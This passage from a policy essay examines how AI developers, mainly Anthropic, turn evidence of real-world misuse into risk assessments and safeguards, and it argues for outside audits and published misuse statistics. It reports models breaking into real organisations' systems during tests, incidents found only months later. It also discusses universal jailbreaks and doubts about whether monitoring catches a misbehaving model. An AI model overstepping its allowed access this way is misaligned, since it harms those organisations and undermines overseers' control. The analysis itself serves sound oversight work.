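Observed use contributes most to the assessment of sabotage by AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 did a lot of work inside Anthropic, and the company could monitor that work for signs of dangerous goals. On weapons, the report's summary cites evaluations as evidence of what the models know about biology and chemistry. It mentions only that the models are commercially deployed and widely used, which doesn't show whether anyone has tried to make a weapon with them or how far any attempt got. Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible"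 and the risk from novel ones as low, with substantial uncertainty. It also conceded that it knew less about how outsiders used its models than about its own use.

Evidence about attackers has a bigger role in the report's account of safeguards. Anthropic lists threat intelligence and monitoring of past conversations among its defences against weapons misuse. It also searches for publicly available "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. If such a technique is circulating, the safeguards are weaker than internal tests suggested. In its account of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says that it updates its usage policy and classifiers according to how people use its models. The company therefore has a regular way to turn observed misuse into better safeguards, but no comparable routine for revising its assumptions about who attempts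 an attack and where they fail.

The August report, which covers events up to 15 July, contains a clearer case of real events changing a rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, including three in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during tests.

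Anthropic had the records of those break-ins but didn't notice them until OpenAI's similar failure prompted it to search its old test runs. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. Because of the late discovery, the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. The same doubt applies to misuse, because a company can store the evidence of an attack for months without anyone looking at it.

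The August report also disclosed that the company's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Any misuse of the models would be hard to identify afterwards, because nobody could read 133 million chats and a classifier would flag many harmless ones. Contractors are also unrepresentative of attackers, because the company or its suppliers pay them and presumably know who they are. Even a thorough search of their chats would reveal little about what anonymous users would have done without the filters.

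Thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves cyber misuse out of its core threats, given how much the incidents affected the report. He also describes the part on automated research, where one expert interviewee estimated that AI had sped up robotics research by 10%. One person's estimate is weak evidence, but no model test could measure that effect. Anthropic could gather similar evidence about weapons by interviewing terrorism researchers and laboratory instructors, and summarising where the people its investigators caught had got stuck.

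### What companies report by choice

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measures what developers publish about subjects that the law mostly leaves to them. It covers 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 183 sources that appeared after release, most of them from outsiders. It scores each for detail on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the labour of content moderators, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand and interpret the results. Developers averaged 0.72 and outsiders 2.62.

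The selection of sources probably exaggerates this gap. A developer's report scores 0 on any subject it omits, whereas an academic paper enters the sample because it evaluated the subject. Suppose two out of ten developers evaluate bias in full detail, scoring 3, and the rest ignore it, so the average is 0.6. If two out of ten academics do the same, the other eight never enter the sample and the average is 3. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that existing outside evaluations are detailed than that outsiders cover everything developers miss.

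Reuel and colleagues also found that developers' reporting had declined, especially on bias and environmental costs. The decline was uneven. The average for new models fell from 0.69 in the first quarter of 2024 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then recovered to 0.66 in the third. Developers' reports rarely covered some subjects, and only about 12% mentioned the workers who label data and moderate content. Outsiders can't easily fill that gap because only the developer knows whom it hired.

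The study largely leaves out misuse, and its interviews with developers are the most useful part on that subject. One developer said that companies run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Developers covered toxic and other sensitive content better, partly because business customers worry about their reputations. A count of malicious users would attract few customers and could embarrass a company, so companies with these incentives would tend to keep it private.

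### Teams that study use and its effects

In March 2026, Anthropic tried to bring some of its own evidence together by founding the Anthropic Institute under its co-founder Jack Clark. The institute combines three existing teams: the Frontier Red Team, Economic Research, and Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI. Anthropic said the institute would use information available only to companies that build frontier models and would report candidly on what it learned.

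The combination is sensible for threat models because the people who design tests of biological or cyber capabilities now work in the same organisation as those who know how users word their requests and delegate tasks. The teams' work since March includes the June report on usage and the September tests of drone software and intelligence targeting. The drone tests are the closest example of what such a merger could achieve, because the red team designed them after investigators had seen similar misuse.

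Anthropic has promised much of the rest but not yet delivered it. In its May research agenda, the company said the institute would release more detailed and frequent data on work, research on which parts of society most need protection from AI-enabled threats, and information about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. It also promised that the institute would shape the company's decisions and increasingly inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission. Neither the founding statement nor the agenda commits the institute to contribute to Risk Reports. If the Societal Impacts team found that novices use Claude very differently from how the threat model assumes, the company could publish the finding as research and leave the threat model unchanged.

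A government team has more independence but less data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a Societal Resilience team that monitors how people and organisations use frontier AI and advises the government on the risks. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* lists the team's four priorities: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. The team chose risks that come from current and near-term systems, could cause serious harm, and are feasible to track. The requirement that risks be feasible to track favours common harms over rare attacks, as does OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable, and fraud and crime is the only priority that is mainly about deliberate misuse.

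AISI plans to map where people use AI, including uses that developers didn't anticipate, study which groups are most vulnerable, build monitoring systems, and test possible remedies. It says that reliable data on the use of advanced AI is lacking. Its stated methods include collecting data from the web and running experiments with users, and it also funds outside researchers. These methods can reveal a good deal about fraud, which leaves victims and public traces, but they are a poor substitute for companies' records for finding out what a would-be attacker asked a model in private.

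Researchers and officials from 13 countries, along with staff of several AI companies, discussed priorities for AI safety research in Singapore in May 2026. The consensus they published in July added societal resilience as a fourth main area of research, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control of deployed systems, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They called for different impact assessments for different harms. For biological and chemical weapons, they wanted uplift studies tied to practical thresholds of unacceptable risk. For sexual abuse images, they wanted measurements of how often the harm occurs and how it affects children. For mental health, they wanted trials with a gradual release, as in medicine. This division suits the evidence, since researchers can count common harms but have to test for rare ones. The consensus sets research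 priorities but does not require companies to supply the data.

### Letting outsiders check the records

Outsiders currently get answers mostly by asking the company. After Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins, Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to it with questions. A follow-up letter from his office lists the questions Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models, period and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. Without those details, the rate of one in 47,000 is hard to interpret. If most runs came from older models that couldn't have broken in anywhere, the rate for the newest models would be much higher.

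Some outside reviewers have seen evidence that the public has not. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report and expected the company to revise the public version in response. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on confidential evidence from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where confidential evidence had affected its conclusions. This shows that a company can let outsiders examine sensitive material without publishing it. But the evidence on automated research concerns Anthropic's own staff and systems, while a review of misuse would require examining the conversations of people who never agreed to it. Thezvi notes that the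 Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but did not.

Brundage and colleagues want such reviews to become routine in the AI industry, as audits are in finance. They found that most outside evaluators in December 2025 had the same access as ordinary users, that companies typically set the terms in confidential contracts, and that neither companies nor evaluators usually published substantial threat models. An evaluator who depends on a company for access, and sometimes for money, may also hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties, observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry, and answer to a separate body that can withdraw their accreditation. A few members of the audit team could read especially sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality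 agreement.

Privacy is a strong objection to giving outside researchers raw conversations, but a much weaker one to letting them choose the questions while the company runs the analysis and releases only totals. Researchers could ask, for example, how often users return to a biology problem after a refusal. This would resemble Clio, except that the company would no longer choose every question. The company would still choose the classifiers, so researchers would need to know the classifiers' error rates.

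An auditor could also check a company's investigations by reading a small random sample of cases. Suppose a company says that its investigators dismissed 10,000 suspicious cases as harmless. An auditor reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. By the rule of three, she can be 95% confident that the investigators were wrong in no more than about 1% of the cases. At two minutes each, this would take her ten hours and expose 300 conversations to one more reader. The sample wouldn't include misuse that the classifiers never flagged, so she would also have to test the classifiers on disguised harmful requests.

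Security is a better reason for secrecy in some areas than in others. A detailed account of how someone got past a biological safeguard could help the next person do it, and naming a scientist under suspicion could harm someone innocent. A company could publish how many biological cases it investigated in a year, and how many it confirmed, without causing either problem. Where the details matter, a government institute with security clearance could read them and publish its conclusions.

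Companies also have commercial reasons to keep usage data private. It shows competitors which products are succeeding, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing it. But competitors would learn little from the number of accounts banned for seeking help with weapons, so commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold figures on misuse. EU law already overrides similar objections for the largest social networks and search engines, which must give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. Legislators could write a similar rule for AI assistants. Chatbot conversations are usually more private than social media posts, though, so researchers should normally receive analyses and not the conversations.

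Mandatory publication could still discourage companies from looking for misuse. A company that doubled its team of investigators would probably find more misuse and look more dangerous than a rival that hardly searched. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring each company to publish how much of its traffic it screened, how many cases its staff investigated, and how many planted test requests its classifiers caught. Readers could then better judge whether a low count reflected little misuse or little searching.
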